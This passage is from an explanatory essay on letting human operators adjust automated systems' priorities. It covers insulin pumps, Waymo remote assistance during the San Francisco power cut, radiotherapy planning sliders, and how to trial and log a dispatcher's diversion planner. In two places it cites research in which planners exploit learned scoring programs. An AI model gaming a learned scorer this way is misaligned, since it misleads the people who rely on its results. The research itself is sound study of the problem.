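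None of this shows what the adjustable target contributed, because the newer system introduced it together with correction doses that the pump gives automatically when glucose runs high, and FLAIR tested the system as a whole. Medtronic has since published analyses in which users who chose the lowest target had more time in range. But people who choose the strictest target may also count their carbohydrates more carefully.

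The settings probably contributed little to the rise in time spent in automatic mode. After the 670G, Medtronic introduced a sensor that needs no routine calibration and a program that can stay at its limits for longer. Both changes can prevent prompts for a blood test, which a different target can't do. A trial to measure the effect of the target itself would have to keep the pump, sensor and program the same and give each person two targets in random order.

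### Driverless cars that ask for help

Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, with no driver in the car. When one of its cars encounters something ambiguous, it can send a request to a remote assistant, who sees the car's camera feeds and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of unusually arranged traffic cones, where the request is about which lane the cones are meant to close. The assistant can answer, tell the car to use a particular lane, or draw a suggested path.

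The car keeps driving itself throughout a request for assistance, and it may reject an assistant's suggestion. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that the cars resolve most requests themselves before an answer arrives. Assistants don't watch the cars between requests. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43.

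The assistant supplies a fact or proposes a route but doesn't change how the car weighs caution against progress, and Waymo describes no control for adjusting those weights. California's rules would allow more. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a remote assistant can give a vehicle "revised goals and/or tasks".

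Waymo relies on the car's ability to reject a remote assistant's advice as a safeguard, but this works better for suggested paths than for answers to the car's questions. If an assistant draws a path through a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the path. If the car requests help because it can't identify something, it has little to check the answer against. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The senator had written to seven companies, and none would disclose how often assistants step in, so outsiders can't calculate how often the assistants are wrong.

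### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars could handle a dark signal by treating it as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns. But in some cases they also sent an assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

Waymo (2026) gave its account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and for the first few hours they had no notable trouble with the signals. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

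The fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of them the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which can't be right because there were only 829 cars in the area. Waymo says the count includes stops with ordinary causes such as congestion. It also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the confirmation requests stopped cars at only a minority of crossings.

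*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written also on behalf of the police and fire departments, lists 42 incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The agency warns that its staff had more urgent things to do than keep records, so the true numbers are probably higher.

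The backlog doesn't explain every incident, because a Waymo was in the way of firefighters heading to the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, well before the surge.

### Why a small surge makes a long queue

Waymo has not published the number of requests, but an invented example shows how quickly a queue can form. Suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, they keep up and most cars wait only briefly. If requests rise to 50 a minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait seven and a half minutes.

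When requests fall back to 35 a minute, the assistants can shorten the queue by only five cars a minute, so it takes another hour to clear. A similar backlog may explain why the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service.

A company that employs only enough assistants for an average day assumes that its cars will need help at different times and for different reasons. In a power cut, they all need help with the same problem at once. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at the university's law school, noted that robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so an assistant who helps each car separately may have to free them in a particular order.

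Under the three-question procedure for choosing a response, a stopped car has plenty of time unless it is in the way. One car waiting at a dark signal is usually a nuisance, but dozens get in the way of ambulances, which makes stopping unsafe for the city even if it is safe for each car. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and thought the cars' software had not failed.

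### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Three days after the outage, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the confirmation requests dated from its early deployment, when it chose to be very cautious, and that it was adapting them to its present scale. By the end of January, Waymo could mark a whole region as blacked out, which sends every car there the reason for the dark signals and reduces the number of requests. It had also added an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals.

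With the regional mark, a person enters a fact once instead of assistants answering the same question hundreds of times. This eliminates the repeated requests that caused the queue, which hiring more assistants would not do. It also removes a human check at each intersection, and Waymo has published no figures on how often those checks caught a mistake.

At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars each assistant covered, although its figures from two weeks earlier imply the average number of cars per assistant. That week, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that a Waymo had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A police officer got into the Waymo and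 drove it away.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new rules on 28 April. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists training and licensing standards for remote staff. Companies must also answer emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of a closed emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message.

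The 30-second limit would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the telephone, but it doesn't apply to requests from the cars, so a backlog like the one in December could still form. The department also requires reports of "immobilizations", but it counts only stops that end with a person driving or retrieving the car, so most of the 1,593 stops would go unreported.

Mary Cummings, who gave the example of the taped stop sign, told Carrier Management (2025) that the federal government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. A California bill, SB 1246, would limit how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. Either measure would add capacity, but a ratio of operators to vehicles that works on an ordinary day may not be enough when every car needs help at once.

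In August, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion to more of the state, after asking how the company would protect riders during disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the outage. The staff replied in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that safe operation on the road was the motor vehicle department's responsibility and that wider policy belonged in a separate rulemaking, which was still open.

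The department then acted on a different problem, barring Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after its cars had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company paused freeway driving across the country. Waymo had used construction cones as an example of when a car would request help. But a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one won't send a request, however well staffed the control room is.

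### Radiotherapy plans

A radiotherapy planner works under almost the opposite conditions. She has one patient at a time, and treatment usually starts days later, so no one is affected while she thinks.

Radiotherapy kills tumour cells with radiation, which also harms the healthy organs it passes through. In intensity-modulated radiotherapy, the machine fires beams from several directions and varies the strength across each one. A computer sets these strengths, which number in the thousands. With a throat tumour, for example, a higher dose at the tumour's edge may destroy more cancer cells but also damage a salivary gland and leave the patient with a permanently dry mouth.

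Traditionally, the planner gives each goal a weight and a dose limit, runs the program, checks the result and changes the numbers. She may repeat these steps many times because she can't tell in advance how much a higher weight on the gland will help it or worsen the results for other goals.

Multicriteria optimization does the repeated computing in advance, producing a set of plans that each strike a different balance between goals. No plan in the set can be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. The planner gets a slider for each goal. As she moves the one for the salivary gland, the program blends the stored plans and redraws the dose map immediately. She might see the gland's average dose fall by 4 units while the dose at the tumour's edge drops slightly, and decide whether to accept that trade-off. She can also lock a slider so that later adjustments don't make that goal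 worse. Absolute limits, such as the highest dose the spinal cord can tolerate, apply to every plan in the set.

Blending works because doses add up. If one plan gives the gland 20 units and another gives it 30, running each at half strength gives it 25. Blending also avoids a limit of weighted sums, which could never choose the compromise airport C. Unlike an aircraft, which must land at one airport, a patient can receive half of each plan, so compromises between the stored plans are available. The machine can't always reproduce a blended pattern exactly, so the final plan may be slightly worse than the preview on the screen.

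### Planning time and plan quality

*Improved planning time and plan quality through multicriteria optimization for intensity-modulated radiotherapy* (Craft, Hong and colleagues, 2012) reports on ten patients with brain or pancreatic tumours whose treatment was planned at Massachusetts General Hospital both with the sliders and in the usual way. *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment plans* (Kierkels, Visser and colleagues, 2015) compares the plans novices made with the sliders for 20 patients with head and neck cancer to those the clinic had made in the usual way.

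| | Craft and colleagues | Kierkels and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planning time, usual method | 135 minutes | About 205 minutes |
| Planning time, sliders | 12 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Doctors' blind judgement | Preferred the slider plan for all 10 patients | No significant difference (3.6 against 3.8 out of 5) |

Both studies found large time savings. In the first, some of the work moved to the doctors, whose time rose from 4.8 to 8.6 minutes per patient because they helped choose the balance. Their involvement may also be why they liked the results. Each doctor reviewed the plans three weeks later without being told which was which, but they were judging a plan they had helped steer towards their own priorities. Some of the researchers had also helped develop the method.

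The evidence on quality is less clear. In the second study, the slider plans gave the salivary gland on the side opposite the tumour an average of 23 units of dose, against 28 in the usual plans, and a statistical model predicted fewer cases of dry mouth. But the two doctors who rated the plans scored both kinds about the same. Opinions and measurements also disagreed in the flight experiments, but here it was the measurements that favoured the new tool.

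The second comparison has the same problem as the insulin pump comparison. The two sets of plans came from different companies' software, so the sliders may not fully explain the lower dose. Both studies measured doses and opinions, not whether patients lived longer or had fewer side effects.

The sliders also cover only the tumour and organs that a clinician outlined on a scan before planning started. If nobody outlines an organ, the program has no goal for it and the planner has no slider for it, so a blend that looks excellent may send the extra dose through that organ.

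### When adjustment works

| | Insulin pump | Driverless car | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person changes | The glucose target | A fact, a lane or a path | The balance between tumour and organs |
| Time to do it | An hour or two before exercise | Seconds, or longer if the stopped car is out of the way | Hours or days |
| Preview | None | The car checks a path before using it | The new dose map, at once |
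| Main evidence | A randomised trial of whole systems, plus company and clinic records | Company and city records | Small studies that planned the same patients twice |

Adjustment looks most successful in radiotherapy, where the planner has time, can see the effect of each change, and is trading between factors that the program already includes. The pump user has a factor to adjust but no preview, and often too little time. These fields differ in many other ways, so the link between these conditions and success is a reasonable inference, not an experimental result. Researchers could test part of it in radiotherapy, because some clinics now replan while the patient lies on the treatment table. If planners do worse there with the same sliders, lack of time is a likely reason.

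The dispatcher with one sick passenger is closer to the radiotherapy planner than to the remote assistant, because she has a few minutes, a ranked list that she can recompute, and a weight for medical care. But if a storm closed a large airport and twelve of her flights needed somewhere to land, she would need about 20 minutes to reroute them all, assuming she took 101 seconds for each, as people at NASA's ground station did. The last aircraft would have flown about 150 nautical miles by then.

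Here the designer can borrow Waymo's regional mark. The dispatcher should be able to enter the closure once, apply a preset to all twelve flights, and review them in order of how soon each one runs out of options. A mistake in the preset would affect all twelve flights, so the planner should show her what it changes on each one before she sends anything.

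## Testing the design and monitoring it in service

Before a dispatcher applies a preset to twelve real flights, the designer should find out how often the preset picks the wrong airport and whether dispatchers notice. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA paper on highly automated aircraft, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues point out that crews do not always react to a failure as designers expect, and that the aviation industry has no well-established document on how to check such expectations.

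A workable order is:

1. Define the measures and write the scenarios. Someone outside the design team keeps some of the scenarios hidden.
2. Run the planner on the open scenarios without people, to search for better default weights.
3. Try the design with a few operators and fix what goes wrong.
4. Freeze the design and compare it with the alternatives on all the scenarios, including the hidden ones.
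5. Introduce it in stages and log how operators use it.

### Four arms

The main trial has four arms. Operators in each arm face the same kinds of event and see the same airport data, but they divide the work with the planner differently:

- Designers' weights: the planner ranks airports with the fixed weights that the designers chose.
- Searched weights: the planner uses the fixed weights that did best when a program tried many sets on the open scenarios. If the planner can recognise the type of event, it loads the best set for that type.
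- Adjustable weights: the planner starts from the searched weights, and the operator can change them.
- Full handover: the planner withdraws its ranking when the event begins, and the operator plans alone.

Wherever there is a ranking, the operator can reject it, as she could at work.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Searched weights against designers' weights | Did the designers choose poor defaults? |
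| Adjustable weights against searched weights | Does the operator add anything that better defaults would not? |
| Adjustable weights against full handover | Is the planner still useful when its ranking may be wrong? |
| Searched weights against full handover | Can a wrong ranking do more harm than no ranking? |

Suppose operators make serious errors in 12% of trials with the designers' weights, 6% with searched weights, 6% with adjustable weights and 9% after a handover. A team that compared only the designers' weights with adjustable weights would conclude that operator control had halved the errors. But searched weights achieved the same reduction without sliders, so the team should change the defaults and would need another reason to keep the sliders. The experiment by Clare and colleagues did not settle whether the improvement came from operator control or from better weights.

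The search for weights also needs checking, because a program that tries thousands of weights can find some that exploit faults in the scoring. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) describes this problem in planners that used scoring programs trained on human preferences. The planner that did best with a perfect scorer was also the one most misled by learned scorers on robot-arm tasks, and it never succeeded at sliding a plate. Experts should therefore inspect the plans produced by the weights the search finds, and the designer should judge those plans by measures the search did not use.

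### Three kinds of scenario

Testers can build all three kinds of scenario from one diversion, keeping the airports and weather the same. In the routine version, the passenger has a deep cut and the default ranking is right. In the wrong-priorities version, he has a heart attack and the default ranking puts too little weight on medical care. In the missing-fact version, he has a heart attack and the dispatcher has already raised the medical weight, but then learns by telephone that the heart unit near B has closed for the night.

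The designer should write down what she expects in each case before the trial. In routine scenarios, operators with adjustable weights should do no worse than those with searched weights. If they do worse, their adjustments are spoiling good rankings. They should do better when the planner's priorities are wrong. When the planner lacks a fact, the sliders can't supply it, so the trial should measure how long operators keep moving them before they correct the planner's information or plan for themselves.

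The missing-fact scenarios are easy to neglect because the team has no ready answer to them. Neogi and colleagues cite a review of major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction.

The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants for AI approval whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions" and whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The agency adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The same applies to giving the operator a slider to adjust the weighting.

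The written list of assumptions supplies many scenarios, but it may miss those that arise from interactions between people. Neogi and colleagues describe work at MIT that extends a hazard-analysis method called STPA to teams. The analyst looks for actions by two controllers that are unsafe in combination, including gaps, overlaps and mismatches in authority. In a diversion, the dispatcher might raise the medical weight and prepare a route to B while the captain, who has just spoken to a doctor, turns towards A. Each action is reasonable alone, but nobody has checked whether there is enough fuel to fly towards A and then go to B.

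Someone outside the team should write perhaps a third of the scenarios and keep them hidden until the design is final. Otherwise the designers will tune the presets to the test. If they change the design after seeing the results, they need new hidden scenarios for the next trial.

Most events in a test session should be routine. If every second ranking were wrong, operators would expect errors and check more carefully than they do on an ordinary shift.

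### What to measure

The trial's first measure is the outcome of each choice of airport. For each scenario, a panel of pilots, dispatchers and doctors who took no part in the design lists every airport that a competent colleague could defend choosing. The trial then records the results of each choice, such as the minutes until the patient reaches suitable care and the fuel left on landing.

A serious error is a choice that nobody on the panel could defend, or a breach of a limit or an order. The designer has to settle this definition in advance, because there will be few serious errors and a vague definition would let her reclassify them afterwards.

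The designer should measure time to decision from when the decisive information reaches the operator, because noticing it is part of the operator's task. The designer should also record whether the operator decided while the decision could still affect the outcome.

The timing of an operator's checks can matter as much as whether she makes them. Neogi and colleagues describe a simulation by Amy Pritchett's group of a delivery service with five electric vehicles and 60 flights. One vehicle had a failing battery. The group tried several ways of monitoring the operation, and none was perfectly accurate. When the workload rose, checks came too late to help.

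The awareness questions should be the same in every arm, except for any about the ranking itself. Useful questions include how much fuel the aircraft will have at the chosen airport and what has changed since the event began. To measure workload, the designer can combine the operators' own ratings with how quickly they reply to routine messages.

Operator preference comes last, and the designer should report it separately. It can help the designer choose between two designs that perform equally well, or reveal an annoyance that would make people stop using the planner, but it can't make up for a rise in serious errors.

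### How many trials

Suppose the designer hopes that adjustable weights will cut serious errors from 10% of trials to 5%. A standard formula gives the number of trials she needs in each arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. That power means that if the true rates are 10% and 5%, the trial has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. The numbers give

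n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 431.

Four arms therefore need about 1,720 trials. NASA's ground-station study fitted about six diversions into a 50-minute session, and at that pace the test would take 287 sessions. If only two of the six diversions have wrong priorities, and the designer wants to compare error rates in those, the test would take 860 sessions.

Detecting a change in the rate of rarer errors takes far more trials. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 trials in each arm, so simulator studies are unlikely to measure error rates as low as those an airline would want in service.

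The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and ten trials by the same dispatcher are not. If she misunderstands the sliders, she may repeat the same mistake all day. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of trials per operator and ρ is the correlation between errors by the same person. With ten trials each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. Forty-three operators would complete 430 trials, but these would provide only as much information as 226 independent ones, and the power would fall from 80% to about 53%. To restore it, the designer would need about 82 operators in each arm.

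The designer can reduce that number by having every operator work in all four arms, so that differences between people largely cancel out. But an operator who has learned in the adjustable arm that the planner undervalues medical care will distrust the planner in the other arms. She should vary the order of the arms and use different but matched scenarios in each, though some of the learning will still carry over.

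Repeating scenarios causes a similar problem. If all 430 trials in an arm use the same eight scenarios, the trials show how operators handle those eight but provide little evidence about other scenarios.

### What a small study can still show

Most teams can afford to test with a dozen operators, not several hundred. A small study is good for finding common faults. If one operator in five would misread a slider's label, a study with 12 operators has a 93% chance of including at least one who would.

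It can also detect large differences. In scenarios so hard that operators choose a bad airport in 40% of trials with fixed weights, detecting a fall to 10% takes about 30 independent trials in each arm by the same formula. Such a result can show that operators are able to correct wrong priorities, but the rates would not apply to ordinary flights. Differences in time are easier to measure than rare errors. If decision times have a standard deviation of 40 seconds across operators, just under 30 operators in each arm are enough to detect a 30-second delay.

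A small study with no serious errors is weak evidence of safety. If the true rate of serious errors is 10%, there is about a 4% chance of seeing none in 30 trials, and if the true rate is 5%, the chance is about one in five. But a single serious error can be reason enough to change the design if the recording shows how the display led to it.

### How the design goes wrong

| What goes wrong | Sign | Remedy |
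|---|---|---|
| The operator moves the weights until her favoured airport comes first | Repeated recalculations stop as soon as one airport reaches the top, with weights far from the preset | Ask her to name an airport first, and show how far she has moved the weights |
| A setting stays on from the last event | A new event opens with weights that differ from its preset | Reset the weights for each event, and mark any that differ |
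| The operator makes constant small changes | Many changes and reversals, while the same airport stays first | Offer a few coarse steps, and show how large a change would alter the ranking |
| Operators never alter the presets | No changes, even in test scenarios with wrong priorities | Practise those scenarios, and make the control easier to find and understand |
| The operator accepts a bad first suggestion | Quick acceptance without a look at other airports | Ask for her main priority first, and show the best airport under another priority too |
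| The operator adjusts weights when she should take over | Weight changes continue during a sensor or control warning | Tell her that weights can't fix the fault, show the time left, and offer manual control |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. Operators may leave the presets alone because the presets are right, so the designer has to look at what operators do in scenarios where she knows the presets are wrong.

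Acceptance is just as ambiguous, because the same fault can make it very low or very high. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe a hypothetical program that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. Controllers who can't understand a recommendation in time may learn to ignore the program, or may follow it without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in what they accept.

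The overall acceptance rate is not enough to tell whether dispatchers catch wrong recommendations. Suppose dispatchers accept 485 of 500 recommendations, or 97%, and reviewers later judge that 20 of the 500 were wrong. If the dispatchers accepted 18 of those 20, they accepted 90% of the wrong recommendations and 97% of the right ones, so their approval hardly depended on whether the planner was right.

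Constant small changes to the weights may be a reaction to an unstable planner. If two airports score 0.712 and 0.708, every weather update may reverse their order, and the dispatcher may keep adjusting the weights to keep one ranked first. Larwood and colleagues recommend hysteresis, which here means keeping the planner's first choice until another airport beats it by a set margin. The scheduler that Clare and colleagues tested similarly alerted operators to a new plan only if it scored at least 5% better than the current one. The margin should not apply to constraints, because the planner has to remove an airport at once if its runway closes.

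The most urgent failure in the table is that the operator is still adjusting the weighting when she needs to take over. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes example requirements that early warnings of a failure should allow for the time the user needs to adjust, and that the operator can take partial or full manual control. Neogi and colleagues add that a safety analysis may be wrong to rely on a pilot who lacks the time, awareness or practised skill to respond. The designer should therefore trigger a sensor failure while the operator has the sliders open, and time how long she takes to leave them.

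### What to log in service

Because testing will miss some hazards, Neogi and colleagues recommend that a company introduce new forms of human-machine teamwork in stages and plan its data collection to reveal problems before they cause losses. An airline could first use adjustable weights for weather diversions with an hour or more to spare, then add medical emergencies once the logs look sound.

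For every event, the system should record:

- the type of event, the facts the planner held, and the version of the software and presets
- each change of weight, with its time and the rankings before and after it
- any fact the operator corrected, and any airport she excluded
- her final choice, when she made it, and her reason in a few words
- what happened next, such as when the patient reached hospital

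The log has to include events in which nobody changed a weight. Otherwise the designer can't tell whether 30 changes came from 35 events or from 3,000. The log should also include events that went well. Neogi and colleagues note that researchers have little data on how people keep systems safe in everyday operations, because most studies have looked at errors.

The total distance the weights moved is one useful summary. If a dispatcher changes the weight given to time from 0.30 to 0.50, back to 0.40 and then to 0.45, it has moved 0.35 in total but ends 0.15 from where it began. A path much longer than the final change suggests that she was searching for an answer. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) used a measure of this kind for a robot that learned its weights from people's corrections. When the robot changed one weight at a time, it made significantly fewer changes in the wrong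 direction in both of the experiment's tasks, and the path was significantly shorter in one of them. Unlike the experimenters, the airline doesn't know the right weights, so a long path is only a reason to look at the event more closely.

Several trends should prompt a redesign:

- Operators make the same change in more than about half of the events of one type.
- They correct the same fact or exclude the same airport more and more often.
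- Decisions take longer after a software update.
- Operators accept wrong recommendations about as often as right ones.

The threshold of one half is a judgement, and an airline may want a lower one for dangerous events. If an operator adjusted weights when she should have taken over, the airline should investigate that one case without waiting for a trend.

Regulators increasingly expect records of this kind. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to support automatic record-keeping, as *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) notes. EASA suggests asking how a company will detect, after deployment, worsening performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour.

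EASA is still developing its detailed guidance on AI. In November 2025 it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. The 2024 issue of its concept paper on AI covered only machine learning and was not definitive guidance. In June 2026 EASA published a proposed new issue that adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, meaning systems that work from written rules and knowledge, and took comments until 12 August. The maker of a planner with a hand-written formula should therefore ask EASA whether the guidance will apply, even if the planner learns nothing from data.

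### From a repeated adjustment to a preset or a factor

Suppose the log contains 40 diversions for heart attacks. Dispatchers raised the medical weight in 28 of them, typically by 0.2, and left it unchanged in the other 12. The designer should first check whether those 12 cases differed from the 28. Perhaps a doctor on board had judged those passengers stable. If the crew can report that to the planner, the designer can make two presets, one for stable passengers and one for the rest.

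If she finds no difference, she can replay the events with the higher weight and ask a panel to compare the resulting airports without knowing which weights produced them. The new preset should then pass a test on events she did not use to choose it. After releasing it, she should count how often dispatchers lower the weight again, since frequent reductions would mean she had raised it too far.

The change should apply only to the type of event it came from. Neogi and colleagues describe a program that learned when a pilot wanted an alert about position errors during landing. The program, developed by a team led by Collins Aerospace, raised fewer false alarms when it could learn separate tolerances for different errors and phases of flight. But the team trained it on scripted responses, and the thresholds it learned depended on their starting values.

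Other repeated adjustments suggest that the planner is missing a factor. If dispatchers lower the medical weight only at night, and only when hospital B ranks first, they are probably working around the opening hours of B's heart unit. Adding those hours to the planner would be better than adding a night preset with a lower medical weight, which would also penalize every other hospital that scores well on medical care.

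To find such cases, the designer can search for one set of weights that reproduces the dispatchers' choices across all events of a type. If even the best set fails often, she should check whether the failures share something the planner doesn't record. Failures can also occur because dispatchers sometimes want a compromise airport that no set of weights can rank first. In that case, the planner needs an adjustable limit.

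A new factor trained only on the logged choices would learn only from options that past planners offered. *Goodhart in the Planner* found that planners exploit a learned scorer in situations its training labels did not cover. The researchers therefore trained a scorer on the first 250 of their 500 labels and used the rest to label behaviour that the planner produced with that scorer. An airline could likewise ask its dispatchers to judge the new planner's recommendations before release, especially those that differ most from past practice.

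The planner should not make any of these changes by itself in service. If a preset shifted after every flight, the dispatcher could not predict what "Medical Emergency" would do the next time she selected it. New presets and factors should come in numbered versions, each with a short note on what changed and a way to return to the previous version.
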